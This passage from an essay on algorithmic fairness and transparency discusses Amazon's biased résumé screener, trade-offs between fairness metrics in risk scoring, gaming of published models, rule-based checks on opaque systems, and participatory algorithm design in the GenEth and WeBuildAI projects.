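The third premise, that people can contest and correct what they can see, is easier to judge with a real failure, and the usual example is Amazon's abandoned résumé screener. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report based on five anonymous sources, describes a team in Edinburgh that began the work in 2014. The team built 500 models for different jobs and locations, each trained to recognise about 50,000 terms from past résumés. The tool gave applicants one to five stars.

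Amazon trained the tool on résumés it had received over ten years, mostly from men. By 2015 the company had realised that the tool was not treating women equally for technical jobs. It marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. Amazon made the models neutral towards these terms but could not rule out that they would discriminate in other ways. It had disbanded the team by early 2017. Amazon told Reuters that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

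A readable model would have exposed some of these faults sooner than others:

- **The word "women's".** A negative weight on this word would have stood out on any list short enough to read. But 500 models with 50,000 terms each could have as many as 25 million weights, so even simple weighted sums would have been far too long. A card with ten job-related items would probably never have included the word.
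- **The two colleges.** Reviewers would have seen the colleges' names, but they would have had to know that only women went there.
- **Masculine verbs.** The tool favoured words such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' résumés. A positive weight on "executed" looks harmless. To see the problem, a reviewer would have needed to compare how often men and women used the word.
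- **The training data.** Goodman, in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, writes that a tool that looks for résumés like those in its training data is virtually certain to reproduce the existing workforce. Somebody could have predicted this before training any model, by asking where the résumés came from.
- **Poor recommendations.** According to Dastin's sources, the tool often recommended unqualified people, and its results were almost random. Testing reveals this kind of fault, whether or not anyone can read the model.

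A readable model would not have helped applicants if Amazon had kept it private. Goodman, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, and other critics told Reuters that job candidates might never know an employer had used such a tool, which makes it very hard for them to sue. The third premise therefore depends on disclosure and on someone having the power to change the decision. Even Amazon's own team, which found two of the faults and tried to correct them, failed to make the tool trustworthy.

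### When fairness measures conflict

A rule can be clear and still be unjust. Burgess's 1928 parole score had an item that counted against recent immigrants. Because anyone could read that item, it is easy to condemn today, but it was still unfair to the prisoners at the time.

People can also agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether it is fair. Suppose that a model flags people who are likely to be arrested again, and that it is equally good for two groups in two respects. In each group, 80% of the people it flags are later arrested (its precision), and it fails to flag 20% of those who are later arrested (its miss rate). The groups differ only in how many people are arrested again, which is called the base rate:

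| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Later arrested | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged and later arrested | 400 | 160 |
| Flagged but not arrested | 100 | 40 |
| Not arrested in total | 500 | 800 |
| **False-positive rate** | **20%** | **5%** |

The false-positive rate is the share of people flagged among those who were not arrested again. It is four times as high in group A, although the model has the same precision and miss rate for both groups. The general formula is

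false-positive rate = b / (1 − b) × (1 − precision) / precision × (1 − miss rate)

where b is the base rate. With the figures above, everything after the first fraction comes to 0.2. The first fraction is 1 for group A and 0.25 for group B, which gives 20% and 5%.

Equalising the false-positive rates would make either the miss rates or the precision unequal. To bring group A down to 5% at the same precision, the model could flag only 125 of its members and would miss 80% of those who were later arrested. To bring group B up to 20% with the same miss rate, it would have to flag 160 people wrongly and 160 rightly, so half of its flags in that group would be wrong. When base rates differ, no useful model can equalise all three measures unless it raises no false alarms.

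ProPublica objected that COMPAS risk scores had a higher false-positive rate for black defendants. Northpointe, which sells COMPAS, replied that a high score was about equally accurate for black and white defendants, and both could be right. Publishing the formula would let everybody check the figures and see which trade-off the designers had made, but people would still have to decide which kind of error was worse. They would also have to ask whether the base rates of reoffending reflected how people behaved or where police made arrests.

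### Gaming a published model

Disclosure can also change how people behave. *Algorithmic decision-making based on machine learning from big data* lists gaming the system among the main objections to full transparency, along with loss of privacy and of companies' competitive edge. If Amazon had announced that "executed" earned points, applicants would all have used the word, and it would no longer have helped to tell them apart.

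Rudin answers this objection by arguing that a well-designed score should be hard to game. A badly designed one is subject to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. She also quotes an argument that if product ratings accurately reflect quality, publishing how they work should lead companies to make better products.

Her reply works for features that help to cause the outcome and are hard to fake, such as a borrower's debts, but not for features that merely tend to accompany it. Suppose an insurer finds that false claims are often for round sums. If it publishes this, fraudsters will claim £1,987 instead of £2,000. The insurer could drop all such features, but it would then catch fewer fraudsters. Openness would therefore make its model somewhat less accurate, even if the model had started out as accurate as an opaque one.

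Features that people cannot change, such as age, are safe from gaming but give nobody a way to improve. Keeping a rule secret does not prevent all gaming, because people who can pay for expert advice may work out the rule when others cannot.

An insurer or tax office could show its fraud model to a court or independent auditor but not to the public. The auditor could then look for unjust criteria, which preserves part of the third premise. But people subject to the model would have to rely on the auditor and could not use the model's rules to plan, which Vredenburgh thinks they should be able to do.

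### Putting a glass box around an opaque system

Even a published model may not make clear which values its designers had in mind. Aler Tubella and colleagues propose checking the inputs and outputs of opaque systems. This would make those values explicit, because people first have to decide what each value means in a particular setting and write it down as rules.

Their example is a bank that uses AI to decide on mortgages. For fairness between bank and customer, the bank might adopt a rule that it must not refuse a mortgage as unaffordable if the payments are below 30% of the customer's expected income. For a customer who expects to earn $4,000 a month, that limit is $1,200. If a neural network refused this customer a mortgage with payments of $1,100 as unaffordable, comparing the decision with the rule would reveal the breach without anyone having to understand the network. For privacy,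 the bank might let the system use only information that customers already give to the tax agency. A couple planning to work part-time after having a baby would then not have to tell the bank, though the bank would take on more risk.

Written rules are also easier to criticise. To ensure fairness between customers, Aler Tubella and colleagues suggest that people in the same five-year age bracket should get the same decision if their monthly incomes differ by no more than $100 and their loans by no more than $5,000. But suppose several people of the same age want the same loan, and their incomes are $3,000, $3,100, $3,200 and so on, up to $8,000. Each must get the same decision as the next, so the bank must either accept or refuse them all. The researchers offer the rule only as an illustration, and a bank could replace it. If a bank never wrote down what it meant by "similar customers", the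 same problem could go unnoticed for years.

The method does not explain decisions that the rules leave open. The bank may still lend to people whose payments exceed 30% of their income, and its network could choose among them for reasons that nobody understands. Aler Tubella and colleagues left building and testing a working version to later research.

Leonelli also acknowledges that somebody has to draw the reasoning diagram in his glass-box proposal, settle disagreements between experts and tell the people affected when the diagram changes. Officials may also give a neat, auditable chain of reasoning more authority than a language model's bare answer, so a mistake in the diagram could do more harm. But written value judgements are easier for critics to find and challenge.

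### Learning rules from ethicists

One view is that professional ethicists should write the rules. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) presents a program that learns rules from cases on which ethicists agree. For each case, an ethicist says which of two actions is better and scores how far each one satisfies or violates certain duties.

In one example, a car must decide whether to take control from its driver. Its duties are to prevent collisions, stay in lane, respect the driver's autonomy, keep to the speed limit and prevent harm to people. If a driver keeps drifting out of lane on an empty road, taking control scores +1 for staying in lane and −1 for autonomy, while leaving the driver alone scores the reverse. The ethicist says that the car should take over in this case, but not when a driver is speeding to get a passenger to hospital.

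GenEth starts with a rule under which either action counts as better in every case. It then tightens the rule until it gives only the ethicist's answer in every case so far. From six driving cases, it produced a rule with five clauses, any one of which is enough to make an action preferable. An action meets the first clause if it is better at staying in lane, and the third if it is better at preventing harm to people.

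Anyone who reads these clauses together can spot a conflict. Suppose a driver swerves out of lane to avoid a child, and the car could take over and hold its lane. Taking over is better under the first clause, and leaving the driver alone is better under the third, so the rule ranks each action above the other. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that so few cases cannot cover everything, and expect further cases to refine the rule. A neural network trained on the same six cases might have had a similar flaw that was much harder to find.

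Anderson and Anderson tested GenEth by asking five ethicists 28 questions about driving, search and rescue, reminding patients to take medicine, and whether to accept a patient's refusal of treatment. The ethicists agreed with the program in 123 of 140 answers, or 88%, and a majority agreed with it on every question. However, 60% of the questions were cases the program had learned from, and one of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed every time. Without that ethicist, the program matched 95 of 112 answers, or 85%. The test also measures only agreement among ethicists. Anderson and Anderson think machines should not make decisions on which ethicists genuinely disagree, which would rule out many of the hardest ones.

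### Letting the people affected decide

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) turned instead to the people affected by the results. They worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers take surplus food from shops to organisations such as food pantries. Staff chose the recipients by hand, often for convenience, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. The charity wanted to share food more equally without making volunteers drive much further.

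The researchers recruited staff, volunteers, donors and people from recipient organisations. Each participant compared 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary recipients, which differed in travel time, local poverty and other factors, and said which should get the food. A program used each person's choices to learn a weighted sum of these factors. Participants could also write their own scoring rules, and those who finished the process chose whichever model represented them better.

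The models then vote on each donation using the Borda rule. Every model ranks all possible recipients, and a recipient gets one point for each recipient ranked below it. If one model ranks three food pantries A, B, C and another ranks them B, C, A, then A gets 2 points, B gets 3 and C gets 1, so B comes first. On average, participants gave staff 46% of the votes, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. A member of staff still makes the final choice from a list of the top 12.

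Ten of the 15 people who finished chose the model learned from their comparisons, and five chose their own rules. One man preferred his own rules even though they matched only 76% of his later choices, compared with 90% for the learned model. He thought policy should follow from principles, not case-by-case judgements. A staff member had written rules that favoured poorer areas, but her choices between pairs gave more weight to travel time, and she decided this was more realistic. The way researchers ask people about their values can therefore affect which values end up in the model.

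The test reported in *WeBuildAI* replayed 1,760 past donations:

| | Staff's choices | Algorithm's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality between recipients (Gini index, 0 = equal) | 68 | 42 |
| Median poverty rate in recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

In a simulation where recipients could not turn food down and volunteers could not decline trips, the algorithm spread food more equally, sent more of it to poor areas and shortened the typical trip. Choosing recipients at random gave an even lower Gini index of 32, so the gain in equality may have come largely from not relying on staff to remember who had received food recently. The researchers did not compare the algorithm with one designed by a single expert, so the test does not show that participation improved the results.

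In interviews, all participants said that including different groups made the algorithm seem fairer and more trustworthy. But one volunteer trusted the charity less after she saw that staff gave little weight to poverty and access to food, the factors that mattered most to her. She still considered the algorithm fair because everyone had helped to build it.

The people who eat the food had no vote. Lee and colleagues explain that the charity had no contact details for them and that they generally knew little about how the food reached them. Staff at the recipient organisations represented them instead.
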